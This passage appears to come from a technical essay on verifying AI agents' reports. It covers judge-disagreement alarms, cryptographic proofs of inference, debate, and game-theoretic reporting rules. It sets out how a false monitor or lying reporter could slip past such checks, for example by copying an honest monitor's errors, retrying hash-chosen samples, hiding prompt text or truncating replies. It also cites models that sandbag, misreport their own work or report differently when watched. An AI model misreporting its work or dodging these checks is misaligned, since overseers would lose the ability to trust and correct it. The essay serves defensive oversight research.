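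Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extends this to questions with several possible answers. The method checks every possible count of correct answers of each type and raises an alarm if none would let all the judges meet the requirement. In the paper's example, two judges compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first, the second or a tie. GPT-4 chose the second answer 10 times, and the other judge, a panel of researchers, chose the first 4 times and a tie 3 times. If both judges must be right on at least 70% of the pairs of each type, the panel's choices allow at most 5 true firsts and 4 true ties, and GPT-4's allow at most 14 true seconds. These add up to 23 of the 25 pairs, so at least one judge must be below 70% on at least one type. Corrada-Emmanuel reports an alarm even for a requirement of 50%, but the paper's counts do not support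 this. With 7 true firsts, 13 true seconds and 5 true ties, both judges could be right more than half the time on every type.

The alarm has no false positives if the questions have right answers. It cannot identify the faulty judge, because which judge is wrong depends on the answer key. It also does not go off when judges agree on a mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel compares this to an error-correcting code that can detect only some errors. A false monitor can therefore avoid the alarm by copying an honest one's mistakes and adding few of its own.

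Rare incidents are again the hardest case. Suppose an honest monitor flags 110 of the day's jobs, including all 10 real incidents, and a false monitor flags none. They disagree on 110 jobs, far below the 400 disagreements needed for an alarm. Requiring each monitor to catch 90% of incidents would not help, because both sets of verdicts are also consistent with a day with no incidents, on which the honest monitor wrongly flagged 110 jobs. Someone has to inspect the flagged jobs to rule that out.

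## Reports that take the form of checkable proofs

So far the monitor has needed evidence from outside the report, because a false report may contain no sign that it is false. Claims about computations are an exception. If an agent reports that a certain program printed 4,817 when it ran on a certain file, the monitor can demand a proof that even a dishonest agent cannot fake. The monitor could also rerun the program, but that may take as long as the original job. Error-correcting codes allow a much faster check because they spread any falsehood over most of an encoded text, so a few random checks will find it.

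### One random check

Suppose an agent multiplies two polynomials of degree 50 and reports the 101 coefficients of the product. All arithmetic is modulo the prime q = 1,000,003, so each number is replaced by its remainder after division by q. The q possible remainders form a *field*, a set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. If one reported coefficient is wrong, a monitor that recomputes one randomly chosen coefficient has about a 1% chance of finding the error.

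The monitor does far better by picking a random number r from the field and evaluating all three polynomials at r. If the report is true, the first two values multiply to give the third. If it is false, the difference between the reported product and the true one is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 100, which has at most 100 roots, so the check passes for at most 100 choices of r. In general, for polynomials of degree at most d over a field of q elements, one random check misses a false claim with probability at most d/q. Here that is 100/1,000,003, or about 1 in 10,000, and a second independent check lowers it to about 1 in 100 million. Each check takes about 200 multiplications, while multiplying the polynomials in the usual way takes 2,601.

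This check uses the Reed–Solomon code, which encodes the 101 coefficients as the polynomial's values at all 1,000,003 points. Any two codewords differ in at least 999,903 positions, so a single wrong coefficient makes at least 99.99% of the codeword wrong. The monitor computes and compares just one position, without ever writing out the whole codeword.

A liar can construct a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at any 100 points it chooses, so the reporter must commit to its answer before it learns r. The other proofs described below need the same precaution.

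### The sum-check protocol

Many claims about computations are claims about sums, such as the number of log entries that meet a condition. Each entry of a matrix product is also a sum, and a language model's computation consists largely of matrix products. The *sum-check protocol* lets a monitor verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds.

Take a log with four numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, at positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The polynomial

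g(x₁,x₂) = 3 − x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₁x₂

takes these values at the four positions, but it also has a value everywhere else. The true sum is 17, and a false reporter claims 16.

1. The monitor asks for g(x,0) + g(x,1) as a polynomial in x. The true answer is 8 + x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 17. The reporter needs 16, so it sends the constant 8.
2. The monitor picks a random number, say 2. The reporter must now defend the claim that g(2,0) + g(2,1) is 8, when it is really 10.
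3. The monitor asks for g(2,x). The true answer is 1 + 8x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, so the reporter sends 1 + 6x.
4. The monitor picks another random number, say 4. The reporter's polynomial gives 25. The monitor computes g(2,4) from the log, gets 33 and rejects the claim.

In each round, a reporter with a false claim has to send a wrong polynomial, which agrees with the right one at only a few points. Unless the monitor happens to pick one of those points, the reporter is left with a new false claim to defend. With n rounds and polynomials of degree at most d over a field of size q, the false claim goes undetected with probability at most nd/q. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses this bound to prove the work of a language model. For a sum of about a million terms (n = 20) with d = 3 and q = 1,000,003, the bound is about 1 in 17,000, and the reporter sends only 80 numbers. Working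 systems use much larger fields, which make the probability negligible.

In the last step the monitor needs the value of g at a random point outside the original table. As with the Reed–Solomon code, the values of g over the whole field encode the table, and changing one entry changes almost all of those values. With four entries the monitor can compute the value itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method for larger data. The reporter first *commits* to an encoded version of the data by sending a short fingerprint, often the top of a tree of hashes. The reporter can later reveal values the monitor asks for and prove that they match the fingerprint.

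### Proofs that need only a few readings

A false reporter might commit to a string that is not a codeword. A *locally testable code* lets the monitor detect this without reading the whole string. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* (Trevisan, 2004) defines it as a code with a test that reads a limited number of positions, always accepts a codeword, and rarely accepts a string that is far from every codeword.

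The Hadamard code is a simple example. Its codeword has one entry for each possible selection of message bits, recording whether the selected bits add up to an odd or even number. The test picks two selections, x and y, at random, and checks that their entries add up to the entry for x + y, modulo 2. If a string differs from every codeword in at least 10% of its positions, each test rejects it at least 10% of the time. Forty-four tests read at most 132 positions and miss such a string less than 1% of the time. However, the Hadamard code needs over a million bits to encode a 20-bit message.

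According to Trevisan, locally testable codes are the core of *probabilistically checkable proofs*, or PCPs. By the PCP theorem, if a computer can check a statement's ordinary proof in a number of steps polynomial in the statement's length, the reporter can rewrite that proof so that the monitor needs to read only a fixed number of its bits, however long the proof is. The monitor always accepts a correct proof of a true statement. If the statement is false, the monitor rejects at least half the time, whatever the reporter writes, so twenty independent checks all accept a false statement at most once in a million times. Spot checks work because any attempt to prove a false statement in this format has errors throughout, whereas an ordinary proof can fail at a single line that a spot check would probably miss.

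The monitor also doesn't need to read all the data that the statement is about if it uses what Trevisan calls a PCP of proximity. Acceptance shows only that the data are *close* to data that satisfy the statement. In the running example, a raw log missing all ten incidents would still be close to the true one. The operator should therefore encode the log first, so that the encodings of any two different logs are far apart.

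Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tested a scheme that requires less computing and does not encode the record of the computation. They divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and committed to the values passed between them. The reporter always proves the first and last chunks, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. If a single one of those 161 chunks is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. Stronger proofs for the chosen chunks would not raise this figure.

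The missing code also matters if the reporter generates the random choices itself by hashing what it has committed to. This common shortcut avoids waiting for the monitor, but it lets a liar alter its commitment and try again. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on a small model. At the 98% escape rate of the 70-billion-parameter run, a liar would usually succeed on the first attempt, so Lim and Yong require that the random choices come from outside, after the reporter has committed. Solberg's fully encoded proof has an error of about 1 in 2¹⁰³, so even a liar making a billion attempts a second would need hundreds of trillions of years to succeed.

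### Proofs that a stated model produced a stated output

A user of a hosted model cannot normally tell which model answered. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the examples of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model and an attacker who tampers with the output. To rule these out, a provider can commit to a model's weights and attach a proof to each response.

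Such proofs were too slow for ordinary use in 2025. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one general-purpose system needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. zkLLM, a 2024 system based on sum-check, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. By the end of 2026, several systems were much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole generated responses from small models. Solberg's Sable handles 32-billion-parameter models on one graphics processor, and Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick (about 401 billion parameters).

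| System | Parameters | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose system, 2025 | 7 billion | 2,646 s |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 0.39 s |
| DeepProve, 2026 | 0.27 billion | 0.69 s |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 0.023 s |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 s |

These figures are only roughly comparable. DeepProve ran on ordinary processors, and the figures for zkLLM, Sable and FlashProve spread the time for one proof over a long text. By default, FlashProve also proves only one output token for each stretch of 1,024 tokens.

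Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model with Sable and, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 70 to 95 times as long with FlashProve. The gap is larger for training. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

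In the running example, suppose each of the 10,000 daily jobs involves one sequence of 4,096 tokens, including the prompt. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove each sequence, at a cost of 6.4 cents, so the operator would need 11 graphics processors and spend $640 a day. Each day's proofs would fill about 1.4 terabytes, and checking them would keep three processor cores busy. Real agent jobs are often much longer. An operator could start by proving the verdicts of a model judge. An outside auditor could then confirm that the stated judge returned "nothing to report" when given the stated transcript.

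Proofs need exact arithmetic, but ordinary inference rounds its results in ways that vary with the hardware and workload. Sable therefore generates proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, this version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. An operator who wants proofs has to run the whole-number version and measure its quality separately.

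### Debates about longer arguments

Many reports depend on arguments that are hard to turn into arithmetic, such as why a large code change is safe. In *AI debate*, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a code change. The dispute narrows to one function, then to one library call, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can settle that last question without understanding the rest of the code.

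Debate uses no error-correcting code, so a false conclusion may rest on a single false step, which the opposing debater must find. The original 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Without it, a dishonest debater can hide the false step where neither side can find it.

Suppose a number is the product of two large primes and the dishonest debater, who claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, and therefore that one of the claims about the ranges is false. The honest debater could find out which one only by factoring the number, which may be infeasible.

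*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids such *obfuscated arguments* by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of work. The method assumes that such an argument exists and that the debaters have the resources to write it. For the code change, the debaters would have to explain every part of the program in advance.

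Their newer *prover-estimator debate* doesn't need the full argument. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimated probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human judge answers the last question. The prover earns a reward only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward grows with the size of that error.

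Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, and can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is usually off by only 10 percentage points, and the prover gains little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can hold a dishonest prover's average reward down. An honest prover can reliably win only under two further assumptions:

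- The prover can answer every subclaim that its argument might lead to.
- The argument is *stable*: if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

If two thirds of many studies find that a drug works, the conclusion that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, that is 1/256 in the drug example and 1/10,000 in the ten-subclaim example. To keep a dishonest prover's reward below these amounts, the estimator would need about 1,500 times as much computing in the ten-subclaim example, not counting the extra computing needed to handle more subclaims. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments because they are too sensitive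 to errors in individual subclaims.

The original version of the main theorem used a faulty definition of stability, which a 2026 revision corrected. Researchers are still studying this kind of *sensitivity*, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a new protocol built around it. It also cites experiments in which debate helped some limited language-model judges check other models' answers more accurately. The theorems also assume that the judge answers the final question correctly and that the debaters really compete, which operators shouldn't take for granted given the peer-preservation results in the previous section.

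### What a valid proof leaves open

In the earlier example, an agent deletes a backup and writes "no files deleted". The operator can obtain a flawless proof that the stated model wrote this sentence in response to the recorded prompt, but the proof, like a signature, does not show that the sentence is true.

The recorded inputs may be false. If someone puts an invented tool result into the prompt, the proof will cover the model's response to that invented result. The monitor must also see the complete input. Solberg warns that a server may add hidden text before the user's prompt, so the user has to insist on a proof about the full sequence. Otherwise, whoever runs the server could use the hidden text to instruct the model not to mention deletions.

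The formal statement may also leave out something the monitor cares about. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short, because its statement does not require the model to have finished. If an honest report ended with "I also deleted the old backup", a relay could remove that sentence and the rest would still pass. Sable closes this gap by including the stopping rule in the statement. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes another gap, in proofs that keep the weights secret. A provider can commit to weights that make a supposedly large model equivalent to a small one. The equations still hold, but users don't get the large model's work they thought they were paying for.

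A proof about a transcript does not cover unrecorded actions, such as those of a script that keeps running after the last recorded step.

### Making more of the conduct formal

A defender of proofs can reply that operators should formalise more of what agents do. This work has begun. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends proofs from single responses to agent transcripts, including calls to tools that the provider runs.

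The deleted backup is a fair test of this reply. Suppose the operator keeps a list of 1,048,576 protected files, and the storage system commits to the disk's contents with a fingerprint before and after each job. The two fingerprints will normally differ because agents have good reasons to change other files, but the operator can require a proof that every protected file is still there and unchanged. If one file is missing, checking 100 at random would find it about once in 10,000 attempts. A proof over the encoded lists would almost certainly expose the missing file without the monitor having to read any files.

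However, the second fingerprint must come from a source independent of the agent. Otherwise, the agent can give a valid proof about an invented disk.

Even with an honest storage system, the proof does not show that the backup is usable. The agent might have deleted the decryption key, which was not on the list, or changed a setting so that the files expire next week. The operator can add the key and the setting to the statement, but only after thinking of them. Restoring the backup on a separate machine would reveal the missing key even if no one had thought to list it, though it would not reveal the changed setting.

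## Reporters that choose what to say

Some facts about an agent's work have no formal proof and don't appear in any independent log, so the monitor has only the agent's report to rely on. A strategic reporter is more predictable than a false reporter that might send anything, because a monitor that knows the strategic reporter's preferences can partly work out what its reports mean.

The best lie depends on how the monitor reads reports. A reporter that wants to hide incidents sends all-clears if the monitor believes them, and changes its reports if the monitor starts to distrust them. Ordinary coding theory avoids this problem because one designer chooses the encoder and the decoder together. Here the reporter and the monitor each choose a rule to suit their own aims, which makes reporting a problem in game theory. The basic concept is the *equilibrium*, a pair of rules such that neither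 side gains by changing its own rule alone.

### Why only vague reports are credible

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what economists call cheap talk: messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender and that the receiver cannot check. They proved that when the two sides' interests differ, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

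In their standard example, an incident has a severity θ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The monitor chooses a response y and wants it to equal θ, so its loss is (y − θ)². The reporter wants a response that is milder by a fixed bias b, so its loss is (y − θ + b)². Let b be 0.1.

Exact reports cannot work. If the monitor believed them, a reporter that saw 0.8 would say 0.7. If the monitor corrected for this by adding 0.1, the reporter would say 0.6, and so on.

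Suppose the reporter names an interval and the monitor responds with its midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals, the reporter must be indifferent between naming either one, so the response it wants there lies halfway between the two midpoints. Each interval is therefore 4b shorter than the one below it. With b = 0.1, two intervals have lengths 0.7 and 0.3, and the monitor responds with 0.35 or 0.85. At a severity of 0.7, the reporter wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both. Three intervals are impossible because the third would have a negative length.

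In general, N intervals require 2N(N − 1)b < 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, and a bias of one quarter or more allows only one, so the report carries no information. With b = 0.1, the report carries 0.88 bits and reduces the monitor's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. The upper interval is narrower because admitting that an incident is serious goes against the reporter's interest.

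The monitor may learn even less than this. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, there is an equilibrium for every number of intervals up to the maximum. With a single interval, the reporter's messages contain no useful information, the monitor ignores them, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

### How noise can help

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) showed in *Noisy talk* that a little noise can make a strategic sender more informative, whereas Shannon treated noise as something to overcome. They trace their idea to Roger Myerson, who imagined a message sent by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time.

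A version for oversight needs two kinds of job and three responses. Half the jobs are clean and half contain an incident. Each cell of the table gives the agent's payoff first, then the monitor's.

| What happened | Approve | Spot check | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean job | 2, 6 | 0, 4 | −1, 0 |
| Incident | 1, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 5 |

After an incident, the agent wants a spot check but wants to avoid a rollback. Suppose first that messages always arrive. If only agents with clean jobs sent an all-clear, the monitor would approve those jobs and roll back the rest. An agent with an incident would then send an all-clear too, since it prefers approval to a rollback. The all-clear therefore can't distinguish clean jobs from incidents, so the monitor spot-checks every job and earns 4.

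Now suppose half of all messages get lost and the agent cannot tell which. When an all-clear arrives, the monitor approves. When nothing arrives, the job still has a one in three chance of being clean, so the monitor prefers a spot check to a rollback. An agent with an incident likes that response best, so it stays silent. The monitor's average payoff rises to 4.5 and the agent's rises from 1 to 1.5. Asking again for missing messages would remove both gains, because silence would once more reveal an incident. With an honest reporter, asking again is the right remedy for random loss.

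In the severity example, Blume and colleagues prove that a small amount of noise helps both sides at almost every level of bias. Their noise sometimes replaces the message with a random one, and the two sides use this by assigning nearly all possible messages to the most severe incidents. With b = 0.1 and a 1% chance of replacement, a third category appears for severities above about 0.95. Because some messages in that category are now random, the monitor responds with 0.89 instead of 0.98, and the reporter becomes willing to use the category. But the average squared error falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300, so few operators would add noise for this reason alone.

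Limiting what the reporter knows can achieve more. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives the example of an art seller who has an original, a convincing fake or an obvious fake, each with probability one third. The buyer gains 1 from buying an original and loses 5 from buying a fake. The seller gains 1 from selling an original or a convincing fake but loses 5 from selling an obvious fake, because that would ruin the seller's reputation.

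A seller who can tell the fakes apart would call the convincing one an original, so the buyer never buys. A seller who knows only that a piece is fake would lose 2 on average by selling it, so they tell the truth, and both sides gain 1/3 on average. An agent that knows which of its faults would show up in later tests is like the seller who can tell the fakes apart, which is another reason to keep alert rules away from the agent.

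Arieli and colleagues also point out that if three or more senders know the same facts and the decision follows the majority of their reports, honest reporting is an equilibrium, because no single sender can change the result. Three senders that lie together can still change it.

### Committing to a rule in advance

The monitor does much better if it can announce how it will respond to each message and then does what it announced. In the severity example, suppose it promises to respond with the number the reporter names, or with 0.1 if the reporter names less than that. The reporter then names a number 0.1 below the true severity, or 0.1 if the severity is below 0.2. The average squared error is 0.009, less than a third of the error without the promise. The monitor knows that most reports are 0.1 too low, but it must not correct them, because a reporter that expected the correction would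 understate by more.

*Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (Vora and Kulkarni, 2020) uses this kind of commitment to define how much truth a monitor can obtain. The monitor announces a decoding rule, and the reporter then sends the message that best serves its own interests. If several messages serve the reporter equally well, the monitor assumes it will send the one that is worst for the monitor. The monitor wants a rule that lets it correctly recover as many different facts as possible.

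Their first example has three unnamed symbols, which can stand for a major incident, a minor incident and a routine job. The table gives the reporter's payoff for each way the monitor might read each job.

| What happened | Read as major | Read as minor | Read as routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major incident | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Minor incident | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine job | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the monitor believes every report. After a major incident, the reporter says "minor" and gains 1. After a minor incident, the reporter does equally well by saying "minor" or "routine", so the monitor must allow for it saying "routine". Only routine jobs are sure to be reported correctly.

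Now suppose the monitor refuses the report "minor". After a major incident, the reporter can report "major", worth 0, or "routine", worth −1, so it truthfully reports "major". It also reports routine jobs correctly. The monitor now recovers two of the three facts instead of one, but it reads every minor incident as routine.

The best rule in general can be found from a graph that has a point for each possible fact and a line between two points if the reporter could pass off one fact as the other without losing anything. In the example, lines connect "major" to "minor" and "minor" to "routine". The monitor can recover a set of facts only if no two of them are connected. Mathematicians call such a set an *independent set*. If two facts in the set were connected, the reporter could send the message for one when the other was true, and the monitor assumes that it would. Conversely, if the monitor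 accepts only the messages in an independent set, the reporter would lose something by any lie among them, so it reports those facts truthfully. The largest independent set in the example contains "major" and "routine".

More options on a form help a cooperative reviewer, but they give a strategic reporter more ways to lie. Vora and Kulkarni (2024), in *Shannon meets Myerson*, suggest that this may be why immigration forms and automated helplines offer so few choices. Their example is a health inspector early in the Covid-19 pandemic who asks travellers where they have been.

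### Linking many reports together

The monitor can often learn more by judging reports in blocks. In an example from *Shannon meets Myerson*, a traveller has been in one of four places, numbered 0 to 3, and the inspector can recover two of them. For a two-day journey, the inspector can recover 2 × 2 = 4 histories by asking about each day separately, but five by using a form that offers only the histories 00, 02, 21, 23 and 30.

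The gain comes from forcing a traveller who tells one lie to tell another. A traveller who spent both days in place 0 would be 0.5 better off if one day were recorded as place 1. But the only history on the form that contains a 1 is 21, which also records the other day as place 2 and loses the traveller 1, so the lie is no longer worth telling.

For a block of n reports, let α(Gₙ) be the size of the largest independent set among all possible blocks. Vora and Kulkarni define the *information extraction capacity* of the reporter as

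Ξ = lim α(Gₙ)^(1/n), as n grows.

A value of 2 means that the number of recoverable blocks roughly doubles with each added report, a rate of one bit per report. The definition generalises Shannon's *zero-error capacity*, which measures how many messages a channel can carry with no chance of error. Both quantities are hard to compute in general.

An easier test uses *chains of lies*, in which the reporter passes off one fact as a second, the second as a third, and so on back to the first. If the reporter loses on balance from every such chain within a set of facts, the capacity is at least the size of the set. In the three-symbol example, the reporter gains 1 by passing off a major incident as minor and loses 1 by passing off a minor one as major. The total is zero, so the set of all three facts fails the test. An upper bound from the same paper then shows that the capacity is exactly 2, and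 longer blocks do not help.

If the reporter lost slightly more than 1 from the second lie, every chain would result in a net loss and the capacity would rise to 3, the maximum. In another of Vora and Kulkarni's examples, the reporter gains by lying in one direction between every pair of facts, so the monitor can learn nothing from a single report. The capacity is still 3, because the reporter loses four times as much by lying in the opposite direction.

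Capacity can be high even when the monitor recovers only a small share of blocks. If every chain of lies loses, the monitor can accept only blocks of 30 reports in which each of three facts appears ten times. There are about 5.6 trillion such blocks, which is less than 3% of all possible blocks but enough to carry 42 of the 48 bits that 30 unrestricted reports could hold.

### A fixed number of alarms

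The most important case for the running example has only two facts, an incident and a routine job. Suppose the reporter gains *a* when an incident passes as routine and loses *b* when the monitor mistakes a routine job for an incident. Suppose also that the monitor accepts only blocks with exactly *k* alarms.

Take ten jobs with incidents in jobs 3 and 7, and let k = 2, a = 1 and b = 2. To hide the incident in job 7, the reporter must raise an alarm about some routine job instead, because a report with one alarm is not acceptable. It gains 1 and loses 2. In general, a false block with the right number of alarms hides some number h of incidents and falsely accuses h routine jobs, so it changes the reporter's payoff by

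h(a − b).

If b exceeds a, every lie has a negative payoff, and the monitor recovers all 45 blocks with two alarms. If a is at least b, no rule works. For any two blocks, the payoffs from reporting the first as the second and the second as the first add up to at least zero, so at least one of these lies has a payoff of zero or more. Every pair of blocks is then connected, and the monitor can recover only one block, so it learns nothing from the report.

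So when b exceeds a, a strategic reporter has no reason to swap the labels of incidents and routine jobs. An independent log cannot always reveal such a swap.

For the operator with 10,000 jobs a day, reports with exactly ten alarms can carry 111 bits, almost all of the 114 bits in a typical day's incidents. But the number of incidents varies. On a day with 12, the reporter's best acceptable report lists ten of them and omits two, and on a day with eight, it lists all eight and adds two false alarms.

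Vora and Kulkarni (2023), in *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, handle this variation by allowing a small share of wrong symbols in each block. They prove that the same threshold applies for two facts. If b exceeds a, the monitor can use long blocks to make the chance of exceeding any fixed share of errors arbitrarily small. Otherwise, the chance of failure approaches certainty under every rule as blocks get longer. They also prove that some tolerance is unavoidable, because if at least one lie benefits the reporter, the monitor cannot bring the chance of an error somewhere in the block close to zero.

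In the running example, a rule of ten alarms a day would hide about 1.25 incidents a day on average, or 460 a year, and produce as many false alarms. A single rule of 3,650 alarms for the whole year would hide about 24 incidents, but the operator would have to wait until the end of the year for a complete report.

If the monitor accepted either nine or ten alarms a day as a compromise, the reporter would name nine whenever there were ten incidents. Vora and Kulkarni tested four rules, each accepting more counts than the last, on blocks of up to ten symbols. Accepting more counts made correct recovery more likely when the sender was cooperative but less likely when the sender was strategic.

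Vora and Kulkarni compare their work with an earlier use of quotas by the economists Jackson and Sonnenschein, who in 2007 linked many copies of one decision by requiring an agent's reports to match the expected frequencies. Jackson and Sonnenschein's guarantee requires only one best response to be nearly truthful, whereas Vora and Kulkarni require every best response to be.

### When the channel is noisy too

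If the link between reporter and monitor is noisy, the rate at which the monitor can recover facts with no chance of error is

min(Ξ, Θ),

where Θ is the channel's zero-error capacity. A better link therefore helps only up to a point. Beyond it, the monitor hears the reporter more clearly without learning any more.

The formula gives no guarantee for the channel in the running example. If any bit may flip, any message could arrive as any other, so the receiver cannot tell even two messages apart with certainty, and the channel's zero-error capacity is zero bits per use. The 2023 paper does not close this gap, because it tolerates wrong symbols that result from the reporter's choices but assumes a noiseless link.

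An operator can still combine the two methods if software outside the reporter's control adds an ordinary error-correcting code. For example, the rule of ten alarms might have a = 1 and b = 2, with a code that fails once in a million blocks. If the true block has ten incidents, a reporter that lies almost certainly loses at least 1. If it tells the truth, it loses at most 10, and only when the code fails and the monitor reads a different block of ten alarms, so telling the truth is still the better choice. This argument would not apply if the reporter did its own encoding, because it could then also send words designed to be misread.

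### What the rule asks of an operator

The fixed-alarm rule is appealing because it needs no independent evidence about individual jobs, but its assumptions are demanding.

The monitor must know something about the reporter's payoffs, at least whether b exceeds a. An agent could plausibly care only about how many of its jobs the monitor stops. Hiding an incident then saves one job and a false alarm loses one, so a equals b, and a quota leaves the agent indifferent about which ten jobs to name. The payoffs may also vary between incidents. An agent that gains 50 by hiding one catastrophic deletion will accept a loss of 2 for a false alarm elsewhere, so the rule is weakest for the incident that matters most. The next section covers changing the payoffs by rewarding truthful reports.

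*Optimal Questionnaires for Screening of Strategic Agents* (2020) relaxes this requirement by letting the receiver face several types of sender. The number of recoverable blocks still grows exponentially with their length, unless the types' payoffs are completely at odds. The growth rate can be low, though, and the operator still has to list the types.

The incident count used to set the quota must also be accurate. In an earlier section's example, tests that the model recognised gave an estimate of 10 incidents a day when the real number was 49. A quota of 10 would then let the reporter hide 39 incidents a day while every report still looked perfect. If the model improved and caused only two incidents a day, the same quota would produce eight false alarms a day.

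Committing to the rule may be even harder. In the three-symbol example, the monitor has to ignore an honest report of a minor incident. On a day with 12 incidents, it has to refuse a report that correctly names all 12. An operator would struggle to justify either decision after an accident, and a reporter that expects the operator to give in will not treat the rule as binding. A program can apply the rule, but the reporter must know about the rule and believe that nobody will override it.

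Finally, having a report rejected must be bad for the reporter. The 2020 paper gives a rejected message a payoff of minus infinity. In practice, an operator might file rejected reports as technical faults, and then a reporter with something to hide would send nonsense. The 2023 paper avoids this by treating every unacceptable report as one particular acceptable one. For example, the monitor could announce that it will read any invalid report as ten alarms about ten jobs named in advance, so that sending nonsense has the same result as sending that report.

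The theory also assumes that one reporter writes the whole block. If 10,000 separate sessions each report on their own job, none can offset a hidden incident with a false alarm about another job, and none has information about whether the day's quota is full. The operator would need either a single reporter for the day or a separate quota for each agent that handles many jobs.

### Strategic, careless or both

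Whether this applies depends on how AI systems misreport. A strategic reporter's errors favour one conclusion and change with the consequences and with what the reporter believes about the monitor, while careless errors need not favour any conclusion and do not depend on who is reading.

The peer-preservation and sandbagging tests described earlier fit the strategic description, because some models reported differently when they knew or believed that someone was watching. These tests show that current models can tailor a report to its reader. They do not establish that models aim to do so in ordinary work, because the instructions in the peer-preservation tests stated the consequence of a low grade, and those in the sandbagging tests were to underperform.

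Other misleading reports appeared even when there was no reader to deceive. Anwar and colleagues' models, for example, learned to write honest-looking traces when they were rewarded only for the task. Changing the monitor's decoding rule would have given those models no reason to write differently.

It is not always clear whether an inaccurate report is deliberate. Fable 5.2's slightly wrong descriptions of its own code could be convenient lies or poor summaries. When Mythos Preview's outputs conflicted with its own reasoning, ignorance was an unlikely explanation, but carelessness can also lead a model to leave out something it knows. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments.

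The most plausible reading is a mixture that varies by model and task. The evidence that models can report strategically is stronger than the evidence that they have the stable payoffs a and b that a quota requires. In the same experiments, the effect of a warning depended heavily on whether the record marked the first cheat as accepted, so an operator who estimated a model's payoffs in one setting could not safely use them in the other.

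Blume and colleagues describe economic models of cheap talk in which a few senders are always honest, or in which lying itself lowers the sender's payoff. When lying is penalized in this way and the possible severities have no upper limit, there can be an equilibrium in which reports fully reveal the severity. Training a model to avoid false statements might create something like this penalty, but nobody can read its size from the model's weights.

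A rule designed for a strategic reporter can fail badly with a careless one, and vice versa. Suppose an honest but careless reporter mislabels 1% of jobs and raises about 110 alarms a day. Its reports would almost never meet a quota of ten, so the monitor would discard useful information. If the reporter were strategic, taking the same reports at face value would be a mistake.

An operator can investigate which kind of reporter it has by changing the consequences of a report while keeping the jobs the same. The operator tells the agent in half the runs that reporting an incident stops the job, and in the other half that reports have no effect. Suppose each half contains 200 planted incidents, and the agent fails to report 15% of them when told that reports stop the job and 5% when told that they have no effect. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely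 explanation. False alarms provide a second check, because a reporter that is avoiding stoppages should raise fewer false alarms when reports stop the job.

A clear difference would be good evidence of strategic reporting. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence of carelessness, because a strategic model might recognise the test and report honestly in both halves.

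## Rewarding accurate reports

The quota of alarms in the previous section works only if the reporter already loses more from a false alarm than it gains by hiding an incident. An AI system's trainers can set these incentives directly. The aim is a reward that the reporter can maximise only by telling the truth. Its design depends on whether anyone will later check the claim.

### Claims that someone later verifies

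Suppose an agent states a probability r that its job broke something, and an engineer later finds out whether it did. Let a be 1 if something broke and 0 if not. Penalizing the agent by the distance between r and a encourages false reports. An agent that believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r = 0.3 + 0.4r, which is smallest when r is 0, so it would report no risk.

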